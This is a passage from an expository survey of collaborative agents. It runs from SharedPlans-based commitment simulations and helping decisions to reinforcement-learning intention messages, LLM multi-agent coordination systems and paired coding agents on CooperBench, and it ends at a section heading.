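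Agents also defaulted more when they knew the collaboration was about to end. By the final week, they defaulted nearly three times as often as agents who didn't know the end date, because a bad record could no longer hurt them much. Glass and Grosz recommend designing agents so that they never know the exact length of their commitment. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but many real projects have a deadline that everyone knows.

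### Free riders

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, compared the ranking policy with one that cuts pay. They used 60 agents, with 2,000 tasks and usually 600 outside offers a week. Under the new policy, the scheduler assigns all tasks at random, but ten of each agent's tasks pay less if it has a bad record. An agent with a default score of *x* keeps this fraction of their value:

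1.04 / (1 + e^((*x* − 5)/1.5))

A further discount, usually less than 20 percent, depends on the whole group's record. Under the scoring rule, an agent that defaults once a week and always has a replacement ends up with a score of about 2, so it keeps 92 percent before the group discount. If it defaults four times a week, its score approaches 8 and it keeps 12 percent.

An agent can predict this penalty fairly well from its own behaviour. Under the ranking policy, its loss also depends on how often the others default, which it has to guess. This difference mattered when Grosz and colleagues increased the number of offers. The table shows how often an agent with an offer had no other agent to replace it.

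| Outside offers, as a share of tasks | No replacement, ranking policy | No replacement, pay-cut policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.91% | 0.94% |
| 30% | 5.15% | 1.98% |
| 50% | 25.45% | 3.79% |
| 75% | 47.81% | 5.56% |

Under the ranking policy, individual income rose until offers reached 30 percent of tasks, then fell as uncovered defaults became more common. Under the pay-cut policy, agents reduced their defaulting more sharply, and individual income kept rising slightly.

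The pay-cut policy generally led to higher group income, and the ranking policy to somewhat higher individual income. But the program discarded the money it deducted from agents' pay. A real team could return that money to its members, which might change the result for individual income.

The best settings also depended on the policy. Agents did best with δ = 0.4 and a weight of 0.1 on brownie points under ranking, and with δ = 0.85 and no brownie points under pay cuts. These values are therefore not estimates of how committed an agent should be in general.

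All these agents had the same settings as their teammates. In *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000) mixed agents that used brownie points with agents that didn't. The agents without brownie points earned slightly more, because they kept all the income from their outside offers while the others helped pay for their defaults. When the experimenters reduced the offers to 10 percent of tasks and eleven twelfths of the agents used brownie points, the agents that used them earned more, at 0.950 on the income scale compared with 0.935 for the others.

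In 2002 Grosz and colleagues traced this reversal to the settings, which they had originally chosen for a large number of offers. The reversal had seemed to show that responsible agents would come out ahead when there were fewer offers. When they found the best settings for a moderate number of offers and tried three new mixtures of agents, the less responsible agents did slightly better each time. But if all the agents were less responsible, they all earned less than if all had been responsible, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

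Grosz and colleagues conclude that the gain is too small to give designers much reason to build irresponsible agents. This is plausible when one organisation designs the whole team, but a company entering its own agent in a shared market might well want even a small advantage. The researchers also point out that the free riding results largely from dividing the cost of defaults equally. If an agent paid the whole cost of its own defaults, it would almost never default, even when doing so would benefit everyone.

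SPIRE leaves out some of the main difficulties of breaking a commitment. The program registers each default immediately and looks for a replacement, so no agent can default without the others finding out. Every agent can do every task, and no task needs two agents. In a real kitchen, Dan's departure could leave Kate waiting for a main course, or unable to lift a table they were supposed to lift together.

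### What Kate might be cooking

To decide whether to help Kate, Dan needs some idea of what she is doing, but a SharedPlan doesn't require him to know her recipe. Kamar and colleagues represent his uncertainty with a *probabilistic recipe tree*. The branches of an AND node are steps she must all complete, and the branches of an OR node are alternative recipes, each with a probability that she has chosen it.

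In the example, the appetizer is mushroom puffs with probability 0.7, and otherwise one of two salads. Together with the main course options, a single tree represents nine possible dinners. The tree's advantage over listing every combination grows quickly as actions become more complicated. If every action has three possible recipes with three steps each, and each step breaks down once more in the same way, there are roughly 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, while the tree's size is on the order of 81.

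The agent evaluates the tree from the bottom up. At an AND node, it multiplies the branches' chances of success and adds their costs. At an OR node, it averages the chances and the costs, weighted by how likely each recipe is. It then multiplies the value of each action by its chance of success, adds up the results and subtracts the expected costs.

Suppose Dan finds that the mushrooms have spoiled. He thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Kate is planning mushroom puffs and a 0.3 chance that she is planning a salad. The remaining numbers are invented. A salad or puffs made with fresh mushrooms would have a 0.9 chance of success, and Dan's lasagna has a 0.8 chance. A complete dinner is worth 100 to the pair, and each successful course is worth another 10. Telling Kate costs 10, and going out for fresh mushrooms costs 30. If Dan tells her, she will make a salad. We can ignore the other costs because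 they are the same in every case.

| What Dan does | Chance of an appetizer | Chance of a complete dinner | Expected value | After the cost of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216 | 21.6 + 2.7 + 8 = 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Tells Kate | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 72 + 9 + 8 = 89 | 79 |
| Buys mushrooms | 0.9 | 0.72 | 89 | 59 |

Both ways of helping are better than doing nothing, and telling her is better. The net benefit of telling her is 81 times the probability that she is planning puffs, minus the penalty for speaking. Dan should therefore tell her if he thinks that probability is above about 12 percent.

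Kate can use the same method to decide whether to ask. Suppose she is planning puffs and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the mushrooms are bad. Asking helps only if they are bad, because she could then change her plan and save the appetizer, so it is worth 0.2 × 81 = 16.2. If the question and answer together cost 12, she should ask. If she thought the chance was only 10 percent, asking would be worth 8.1, and she shouldn't. Kamar and Grosz also studied when an agent should interrupt a human teammate, given that responding has a cost for the human.

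These rules avoid two weaknesses of the 1996 axioms for helping. An agent no longer has to be sure that its help will work, and it counts the benefit to the whole group instead of only its own savings.

### Chips and traps

Kamar and colleagues tested the rules in Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured squares by giving up chips of matching colours. In their version, some squares could become traps. One player, the observer, could see the traps, but neither player could see the other's chips. The players got 100 points for the main goal and 10 for each smaller goal. Their scores depended on each other, which gave them an incentive to help. Each result was an average over 500 games.

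In the first experiment, the observer could give its partner chips. Using the rule gave better results than giving a random chip. It also gave better results than never helping, but the difference was not always significant when the observer knew little about its partner's chips.

The second experiment compared four communication policies: the observer used the rule for informing, its partner used the rule for asking, the observer always reported the traps, or neither communicated. The two rules did at least as well as the other policies at every cost tested. Informing worked best when the observer had a good idea of its partner's chips and so could tell which traps mattered. Asking worked well when traps changed often. A player that overestimated how often they changed would ask needlessly, and one that underestimated it would fail to ask when it should.

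The alternatives were mostly fixed policies, such as always reporting or never helping, and none reasoned from the SharedPlans axioms about what its partner needed. Kamar and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as a victory over "purely axiomatic" methods. The players also knew the true probabilities with which the game dealt chips and laid out boards. The experiments therefore show that weighing costs improves performance when the estimates are good, but not how an agent should get good estimates of a partner it has just met.

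### Does the calculation replace the intention?

In the rules themselves, the calculation supplements intending-that. An agent considers helping only if it is *committed* to the group's success, which Kamar and colleagues define as having a SharedPlan with the group and intending that the group select the recipes the agent believes are best for it. The calculation then determines whether the agent should form an intention to help. Grosz and Hunsberger describe intentions-that as generating decision problems for the agent, and expected utility is one way to solve some of them.

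However, commitment in this sense also requires Kate to intend that she and Dan do whatever is best for the group, which can conflict with her intention that Dan be able to make his lasagna. If she decides that spinach squares and spaghetti would make a better dinner, she has a reason to take his lasagna pan. She still intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, because commitment requires a SharedPlan, but the utility calculation gives that intention no special protection.

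The Colored Trails experiments do not show whether the distinction matters in practice. All the players were trying to maximise the same joint score, so an agent with no intentions, programmed to maximise that score, could have made the same choices.

SPIRE comes closer to replacing intending-that. Its agents consider what they would lose by defaulting and, in some versions, how defaulting would affect their opinion of themselves, but they don't check whether it will leave a teammate unable to do her part. They also reconsider their commitment with each offer. The filter proposed by Bratman and colleagues would normally have ruled out most of these offers, but SPIRE doesn't penalize its agents for deliberating.

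### What to tell a care team

Kamar's rule for informing compares telling a partner now with not telling her at all, but waiting is often better. If Dan waits and sees Kate washing lettuce, he may never need to mention the mushrooms.

Amir, Grosz and Stern (2014), in *To Share or Not to Share?*, added this possibility. They were designing agents to support people who care for children with complex medical conditions, including doctors, therapists and non-medical carers. These people agree on general goals but plan their own parts separately, and they often learn things that nobody anticipated. In their model, an agent with new information decides at each step whether to share it with its partner. The agent represents its partner's plan as a recipe tree and takes into account what her future actions may reveal about that plan.

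In a modified version of Colored Trails, the agents that could wait did better at every cost of communication.

| Cost of a message | Average score, tell now or not at all | Average score, able to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.67 | 77 |
| 10 | 65.17 | 75.57 |
| 20 | 60.17 | 72.83 |
| 30 | 55.17 | 70.03 |

The scores in the middle column fall by exactly half a point for every extra point of cost, as they would if the older agent spoke in half of the games regardless of the cost. Scores in the last column fall by less than 0.3 points, which suggests that waiting often made the message unnecessary.

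Amir and colleagues also compared the new agent with a joint strategy computed in advance with knowledge of everything the agents might observe. The new agent scored about 1 percent less when the penalty for sending a message was 5, and 11 percent less when it was 50.

Even this method requires a model of what the partner might be doing, which is hard to provide for a care team that revises its plans for months. Amir, Grosz and Gajos therefore do without one in *Mutual Influence Potential Networks*. Their system records which items each person works on and which items people tend to change in the same session. To decide what to tell a person, it scores each item by combining how central it is to the team's work, how closely it is connected with her, and how closely it is connected with what she is working on now. It tells her about only a few of the highest-scoring items. *Personalized Change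 Awareness* uses the same kind of network. The idea is that a neurologist may change a patient's treatment but will probably keep dealing with the same types of problem.

Amir and colleagues tested the method on the editing histories of 24 Wikipedia articles, using it to predict which paragraphs the next author would change. On average, the author changed 87.7 percent of the five paragraphs the method ranked highest, compared with 69.5 percent of randomly chosen paragraphs and 71.8 percent of the most recently edited ones.

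That best result came from a version that looked only at how central a paragraph was. Taking the author into account improved the predictions for just eight of the articles, typically longer ones. Amir and colleagues reasonably point out that Wikipedia authors rarely divide up the work. Medical specialists do, so a specialist's role should be a better guide to what she needs to know. But she may also need to know about something outside her usual work, such as a drug from another doctor that interacts with her own prescription. Predicting people's next edits is little evidence that the system would find such information.

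## Agents that broadcast their plans: from reinforcement learning to language models

Amir and colleagues' agents decide when to tell a partner about something that has happened, whereas an intention message is about what the sender plans to do. In SharedPlans, an agent sends an intention message because it has reason to think the message will help bring about something it intends. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and they can learn what to put in their messages the same way.

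### An imagined future as a message

Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take a car's turn signal as their model. It shows other drivers where the car is about to go, which a description of what its driver sees would not tell them. Most earlier schemes had agents send a summary of their past and present observations, and Kim and colleagues wanted the message to cover the future as well.

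At each time step, an agent does the following:

1. It observes its surroundings and chooses an action.
2. One neural network predicts what the other agents will do, and another predicts how the agent's own observation will change as a result.
3. The agent applies its policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, to the predicted observation. This gives its predicted next action.
4. It repeats the predictions until it has an imagined trajectory of *H* steps, of which only the first is real.
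5. It compresses the trajectory into a list of numbers and sends this to the others, who receive it at the next time step.

The compression uses attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The agent computes a vector *q* from the latest messages, and two vectors, *k*ₕ and *v*ₕ, from each step *h* of the trajectory. The weights and the message are then

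αₕ = exp(*q*·*k*ₕ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), and *m* = Σₕ αₕ*v*ₕ,

where *d* is the length of *q*. Suppose a car has imagined three steps and reaches a junction in the second. If the scaled products are 0, 2 and 1 (invented numbers), the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the message mostly reflects what the car expects to do at the junction.

Kim and colleagues built this on MADDPG, an algorithm that lets agents use each other's information during training but has them act separately afterwards. They trained the attention weights on how each message affected all the agents' success, so the messages came to contain whatever helped the others act.

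They tested the scheme in three simulated environments. In one, two to four predators tried to capture nine prey, and the team of four had to do so in pairs. In another, three agents each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. In the third, three or four cars crossed a junction, turning left or right or going straight on. Each car could see the others' positions but not their routes.

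The scheme significantly outperformed the other communication methods in the comparison. Agents that sent only their current observation and action did about as well as agents that sent nothing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the delay, which makes the message out of date by the time it arrives.

However, the message is only a forecast. At the next step the sender receives new messages and can choose a different action. Nothing makes it resist reconsidering its plan, as an intention in Bratman's sense would. The forecast also assumes that the messages the sender has just received will stay the same for all *H* steps, because predicting future messages caused larger errors. Training makes the messages useful to the other agents, as an intention that they succeed might, but the sender can't work out what an unfamiliar partner would need to know.

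### When everyone announces and everyone adjusts

A forecast is particularly unreliable if all the agents respond to each other's forecasts at once. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this problem "message deceiving", though it can arise without any agent intending to deceive. Suppose two agents with observations *o*₁ and *o*₂ announce the actions ũ₁ = π(*o*₁) and ũ₂ = π(*o*₂). Each then takes the other's announcement into account, so the first agent does *u*₁ = π(*o*₁, ũ₂) and the second does *u*₂ = π(*o*₂, ũ₁). If either action differs from the one announced, the other agent has adjusted to something that won't happen.

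Kate and Dan would do this if each announced a dish that needs the lasagna pan and then gave it up for the other's sake.

The paper's remedy is for only one agent, the leader, to share its intention. The leader chooses an action without hearing from the follower and announces it, and then the follower chooses. The paper tests this in simple games where two agents each pick one action and a table gives their common reward. Pairs of agents failed to find the best combination of actions when neither shared its intention and when both did.

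This makes the leader's message reliable, but the leader ignores the follower. If Dan leads, Kate can safely plan around his lasagna, but he won't find out that she has spinach that won't keep until tomorrow. In a SharedPlan, each cook intends that the other succeed.

### Goals, sub-goals and preferred helpers

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text, made it possible to give intention messages more structure. In ReMALIS, a system that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Collaborative Intelligence*, an agent's intention has four parts:

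- its current goal;
- a set of related sub-goals;
- a probability distribution over which sub-goal it will pursue next;
- the teammate it would like to handle each sub-goal.

If Kate were such an agent, her goal might be to make the appetizer, and her sub-goals to wash the mushrooms and roll the pastry. She might be 80 percent likely to roll the pastry next, and want Dan to wash the mushrooms.

Agents periodically broadcast their intentions. A neural network trained to maximise a reward for good coordination turns each incoming message into a belief about the sender's intention. When sub-tasks do not fit together, a signal goes back to the part of the system that plans them.

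Qiu and colleagues used two large datasets, one of traffic scenarios and one of web activities such as booking flights. With full intention sharing, 91 percent of sub-tasks were aligned on easy tasks, 71 percent on medium ones and 62 percent on hard ones, compared with 31, 23 and 17 percent without communication. More limited sharing gave results in between. Full sharing also cut coordination time on hard tasks from 1,198 to 521 milliseconds.

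The paper reports two different overall accuracy scores for ReMALIS on web tasks of all difficulties combined. The text gives 55.37 percent, but the main results table gives 21.42 percent and lists 55.37 percent under "Hell", the hardest traffic level. A combined score should lie between the scores for easy and hard web tasks, 73.92 and 38.37 percent. Only the figure in the text does, and another table gives 55.4 percent for the full system on web tasks. But the competing systems' combined scores in the main table are also below their scores on hard tasks, so the error may affect the whole column. ReMALIS has the highest score in every column of that table, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

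The fourth part of the intention resembles the assignment of subactions in a SharedPlan, but it records only what the sender would like. If Kate's message names Dan for the mushrooms, he can infer that she wants him to wash them, but they don't have a plan for the mushrooms until he has agreed and she knows it. The distribution over next sub-goals is also weaker than an intention. An agent that is equally likely to do two things has not yet decided between them, so the two options are closer to potential intentions.

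### Predicting a partner's beliefs

Broadcasting an intention wastes a message when the partner already knows it or wouldn't be affected by it. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoBel-World, in which an agent estimates what its partner believes and plans before deciding whether to speak.

The agents store beliefs in a simple notation. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana", a zero-order belief about the world. If Bob tells her that he has found an apple in the bedroom, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom", a first-order belief about what he thinks. Before starting, the agents agree on which kinds of belief the task requires. One proposes a list and the other criticises it.

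During the task, an agent goes through these steps, using a language model for each:

1. It updates its beliefs from what it sees and from any messages.
2. It predicts how the world may change and makes its own plan.
3. It predicts its partner's beliefs and, from those, its partner's plan.
4. It looks for beliefs that only one of them holds, such as where the apple is, and for actions that may conflict, such as both exploring the same room.
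5. If it finds a problem, it sends a message with the relevant beliefs and its own intentions. Otherwise it gets on with its plan.

The tests took place in two simulated homes. In TDW-MAT, two agents had a limited time to carry ten objects to a destination. In C-WAH, they did household tasks such as setting a table, and received either a symbolic list of everything in the room or a camera view. Wang and colleagues compared CoBel-World with CoELA, which follows a fixed routine of writing a message and then planning, and CaPo, whose agents hold a discussion whenever certain events occur. The table gives the results with all three using the language model GPT-4o. A token is a word or part of a word.

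| | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT: share of sub-tasks completed | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| TDW-MAT: message tokens per episode | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |
| C-WAH, symbolic: steps to finish | 60.5 | 59.9 | 52.3 |
| C-WAH, symbolic: message tokens | 993 | 11,324 | 314 |
| C-WAH, camera: steps to finish | 99.0 | 98.7 | 71.3 |
| C-WAH, camera: message tokens | 931 | 7,099 | 290 |

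CoBel-World also came first on average when run on two other language models. When Wang and colleagues removed belief updating and prediction, the agents needed 68 steps on the symbolic tasks, compared with 55 when they removed only the special notation. Reasoning about the partner seems to matter much more than the format of the beliefs. A CoBel-World agent paired with a CoELA agent also did better than two CoELA agents, so some of the benefit remains when only one partner reasons this way.

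The reduction in messages is large, but the count includes only tokens that agents generate for communication. It excludes the tokens they generate while predicting each other's beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show whether CoBel-World needs less computation overall.

In SharedPlan terms, the agents represent the first level of mutual belief and part of the second, which is enough for many practical purposes but not all. For example, after Kate reads Dan's note about the pan, she has to represent that Dan doesn't know that she knows in order to see why she should answer. Expressing this would take one more level than the notation has.

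The agents also have no agreed recipe or assignment of tasks. Alice predicts Bob's plan, but Bob has not promised to follow it. Even a correct belief about the partner may not affect what an agent does. In one of the failures Wang and colleagues report, Alice believed that Bob was in the office but went to explore it anyway. If she had intended that they search separately, Grosz and Kraus's axiom against conflicting intentions would have required her to choose another room. CoBel-World leaves the choice to the language model. In another failure, the model planned to put a loaf of bread inside an orange, but it usually chooses sensibly.

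### Checking plans before anyone acts

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) counts the time agents spend thinking. The framework records each agent's plans and messages alongside what happens in the environment. A *committed plan* consists of the task the agent is working towards and the actions it intends to take. The environment moves forward only when every agent has a plan. An agent then follows its plan until it finishes, fails or receives a message. After a message, it decides whether to resume or replan.

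For each task, the agents must together satisfy conditions on when they act, where they are, how many capable agents take part, and which tools or earlier steps the task depends on. In MA-Crafter, a game about gathering resources, one agent can collect wood without a tool, but collecting iron takes three agents with stone pickaxes, all next to it and collecting at the same moment.

A component called COOP²-Repair checks the plans before the agents act. It groups agents that have the same target and estimates the probability that each group will meet each condition. If a probability falls below a set threshold, it opens a temporary channel for that group and identifies the task and the condition unlikely to be met. For example, if two agents plan to collect iron while the third is chopping wood, the component predicts that too few agents will collect iron. The two can then use the channel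 to contact the third, who joins the discussion.

Most of the experiments tested ordinary communication without repair. Agents sent no messages, followed a leader, or spoke in a fixed order before acting. An episode ended when the agents ran out of game steps or real time. The table shows their average scores in MA-Crafter over five runs.

| Team | No messages | Leader | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
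| 3 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| 3 agents, Llama-Scout | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |
| 6 agents, Llama-Scout | 32.6 | 50.8 | 19.8 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |

Having a leader helped the larger teams of weaker models. In every other case the silent agents scored highest, although the most valuable resources required several agents to act together. Copies of the same model with the same instructions may often have picked the same target without discussing it. The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 406 for the three silent GPT-5.4 agents.

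GPT-5.4 agents made more feasible plans when they exchanged messages. In three-agent teams, the measure of missing tools and prerequisites fell from 0.24 without messages to 0.11 with a leader and 0.07 when agents spoke in a fixed order. But the agents completed only 68 game steps with a leader and 54 with a fixed order in the time available, compared with 100 when silent. Agents speaking in a fixed order also tended to follow whoever spoke first, which made them slower to move on to more valuable resources.

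The evidence for COOP²-Repair is thin. Yang and colleagues say it improves task success, but they illustrate this with a trace of one run by three GPT-5.4-mini agents and give no table of scores with and without it. In that run, the agents had enough wood to make tools but kept collecting more. After the first repair discussion they turned to crafting, and later they reached stone and coal. This is encouraging, but the agents might have made the same change without the discussion. It is also not obvious which condition the check flagged as likely to fail, since collecting wood has so few conditions.

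COOP²-Repair resembles the part of SharedPlans that deals with ability. Grosz and Kraus's predicate CBAG also concerns whether a group can do an action under its constraints, and opening a channel when the group can't is a way of repairing a partial plan. But in COOP²-Repair, a separate program with access to everyone's plans looks for problems, so an agent can contribute to a repair without being committed to its teammates' success. In a SharedPlan, Kate has reason to look out for Dan because she intends that he succeed.

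The check also groups agents by task. If Kate's group is making spinach squares and Dan's is making lasagna, each may have enough cooks and a workable recipe. The program will find the conflict over the pan only if its estimate for one dish accounts for what the other group will use.

### Registering intentions in a factory

A shared register could expose a conflict like this between agents with different tasks. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes such a register for factories where schedulers, energy managers and vehicle fleets pursue separate goals with the same equipment. Engineers currently translate a goal into machine settings and discard the reason for it. Two systems can then work against each other until something fails, or a system can keep working on an order the customer has cancelled.

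In the proposed layer, an intention consists of a goal, a general strategy, requirements and the context in which it applies. A person or agent states an intention in ordinary language, and a language model converts it into this form using a fixed vocabulary. The register keeps it until someone updates or retires it. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, compares each new intention with the active ones. It reports a conflict when two intentions concern the same resource at overlapping times and have incompatible requirements.

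Markaj and colleagues tested one scenario. A production scheduler intends to run a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00, drawing about 92 percent of peak electrical load. An energy manager intends to keep the total load below 80 percent from 13:00 to 17:00. When the second intention arrives, the program finds that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points. It explains the conflict and suggests reducing the batch's demand or delaying it until 17:00. In a simple simulation, the load exceeds the limit without the register but stays below it when the batch is delayed.

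This shows that the mechanism can work, but the conflict is easy to find because the two statements give the resource, the times and the percentages explicitly. Comparing intentions in pairs would also not be enough in a busier factory. Three batches that each draw 30 percent stay within the limit alone or in pairs, but all three together need 90 percent and exceed it.

The energy manager's goal is a good example of an intention-that, because the manager can't keep the total load down without the cooperation of others. The scheduler has no such intention, so it could satisfy every SharedPlan axiom and still run its batch, since this conflicts with nothing it intends. The register makes up for this by comparing intentions across agents. It could also have found Kate and Dan's conflict over the mushrooms, if both recipes listed them.

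However, the register only gives advice, and a person or the agent concerned decides whether to follow it. Like the flatmates who share one pan to cook for separate guests, the scheduler and the energy manager have no common goal, agreed plan or commitment to each other. The register also can't yet check whether an agent is doing what it said it would do, which Markaj and colleagues leave for later work.

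### Three robots and a cheese sandwich

All these systems depend on agents recognising which information matters to the others. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) show how agents can fail to do this. They cite Grosz and Kraus's work on SharedPlans, as well as Cohen and Levesque, Jennings and Tambe, but study robots controlled by general-purpose models that take in images and text.

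In one of their simulated tasks, three robots must decide whether to serve Bob a sandwich. The first knows that he reacts to cow's-milk cheese but has only bread on its plate. The second knows how a cheese's colour indicates the kind of milk, but has a tomato and a sausage. The third has a deep-yellow cheese but knows neither fact. Each checks what it knows against its own plate, finds nothing wrong and votes to proceed. They spend the rest of the discussion on whether they have all the ingredients.

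Teymoorianfard and colleagues examined 33 private facts that robots in the kitchen needed to share but never did. For 27 of them, the robot had at first considered the fact only in relation to what it could see.

The example is also a problem for the SharedPlans account of communication, which relies on agents seeing how a message would help. The robot that knows about Bob's allergy may intend that the sandwich be safe, but it doesn't realise that its information is relevant to another robot's plate. A duty to report certain facts, whether or not they seem relevant, would be more useful here.

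HUDDLE, the protocol that Teymoorianfard and colleagues propose, imposes such a duty. The robots go through these stages:

1. **Grounding:** they ask each other about anything unclear or missing from their own view.
2. **Share:** they report their private facts and then what they can see, in at most three statements each. They don't vote yet.
3. **Assess:** they mark each condition of the task as satisfied, failed or unknown, and plan how to find out what is still unknown.
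4. **Discuss:** they compare these assessments and vote.

Before a robot moves or inspects something, it must announce the action and its purpose. Its teammates can comment, and the robot then confirms, revises or withdraws the action. In an optional final stage, the task stops if a minority still calls for stopping after the robots have reconsidered.

The announcements matter most in a bedroom task where the robots must find out whether to give someone a medicine. Each clue shows where to look for the next, and a robot can inspect only one of two places. When the robots could talk freely, the one that needed to know which package to inspect moved its camera in the first round of all 60 runs, before anyone could tell it, and chose the wrong place half the time. Under HUDDLE, it usually waited until the team had a plan. The team missed a necessary reading in 42 percent of runs, down from 90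 percent.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues compared HUDDLE with free discussion in three household settings and a hospital. A team that always stopped would be right half the time. With the optional stage, HUDDLE raised a single model's accuracy by up to 42 percentage points in the bedroom, 38 in the living room, 18 in the kitchen and 17 in the hospital. Instructing the robots to share all their private information, or letting them talk for longer, did not consistently help.

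The table compares accuracy in the bedroom over a similar number of rounds, which separates the effect of announcing actions from that of the rest of the protocol.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 46% | 50% |
| Free discussion, with announcements and review | 50% | 67% |
| HUDDLE with the optional stage | 70% | 85% |

Announcing an intention helped one model considerably and the other very little. Teammates can't comment usefully on a proposed inspection if they haven't identified what information the team needs.

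The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were almost always right in the household settings without the protocol. In a harder version of the hospital task, the protocol raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 8 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 17. Each task had only twelve versions, so a gain of 8 points amounts to one version. However, the share of runs in which the team also found and used all the necessary evidence rose from 75 to 88 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 71 to 96 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, which makes a real benefit more likely.

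HUDDLE provides more of a SharedPlan than the other systems. Everything the robots say appears on a board that all of them can read in the next round. Since they know this and the channel is reliable, they have good grounds for mutual belief about what each has said. The robots also mark conditions as unknown and plan how to settle them, which is similar to Lochbaum's subsidiary plans for missing knowledge. Teammates review announced actions and can accept or reject them, which a broadcast alone doesn't allow.

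Commitment is still mostly absent. A robot that confirms an action doesn't have to tell the others if it later can't carry it out. The team decides by majority, so an outvoted robot need not intend that the team do what the others chose. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also assume all the robots are honest. The robots' tasks end when the team has decided whether to proceed, so no robot has to keep its word while the others rely on it.

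## Two coding agents in one repository: stated intentions and broken commitments

Two programmers who change the same program at the same time each have to rely on what the other says they will do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts pairs of language-model agents in this position. Each agent adds one new feature to an open-source library and can't see its partner's feature description or code, but the two can message each other at any time. When both have finished, an evaluation program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

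CooperBench has 652 such tasks, in 12 libraries and four programming languages. The researchers wrote the features, tests and reference solutions, starting from changes that real contributors had made. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. For each set of features, the researchers also wrote one solution that implements all of them, to make sure they were compatible. But in 77.3 percent of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting changes.

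For comparison, a single agent implements both features. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer models than Khatua and colleagues tested, and the table lists those scores first.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks only) | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
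| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded only slightly less often when agents split the work, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half as often, much as the leading models had in January. The setups differed, so the table doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's better result comes from the model itself. GPT-5.5 did better still, at 61.8 percent, in a team with a lead agent, a shared record of tasks and a shared scratchpad.

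Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is natural if every extra agent brings a feature that must also work. The two-agent result matches an independent 83 percent chance of success for each feature. At that rate, three agents would succeed about 57 percent of the time and four about 47 percent, both higher than the observed rates.

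### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

With four of the five models, pairs of agents that could message each other produced significantly fewer merge conflicts than pairs that couldn't. But messaging made no significant difference to success with any model, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it.

The way the evaluation program merges the code is part of the explanation. It first tries an ordinary merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it keeps both agents' versions of the conflicting lines. If that fails too, a small language model cleans up what is left. The table shows the share of tasks solved after each stage.

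| | GPT-5, silent | GPT-5, with messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, silent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 13.9% | 20.4% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Keeping both versions | 26.7% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Tidying up | 27.9% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by nearly half. The later stages then repaired so many of the conflicts between agents working without messages that this advantage disappeared. The messages therefore achieved little that a simple merging program couldn't do afterwards, though they would have been worth sending in a project without one.

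The agents' messages also help explain the result. In one task, both had to extend a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent was adding an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the second an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options itself. It then reported that the function would treat "CA" and "ca" as different by default, although the first agent had correctly stated the opposite. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed, which fits Grosz and Kraus's view that working together takes more than staying out of each other's way.

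Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing where to edit but neglect what the code should do. But their instructions encouraged this. They told the agents that they must prevent merge conflicts and should name exact files and line numbers. They did not tell the agents to agree on default values or on how the two features should work together.

The instructions also gave each agent only its own feature as its task, but the scoring treated the agents as if they shared a goal. It would be useful to know how the same agents perform when they are explicitly given both features as a joint goal.

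### Three failures and a success

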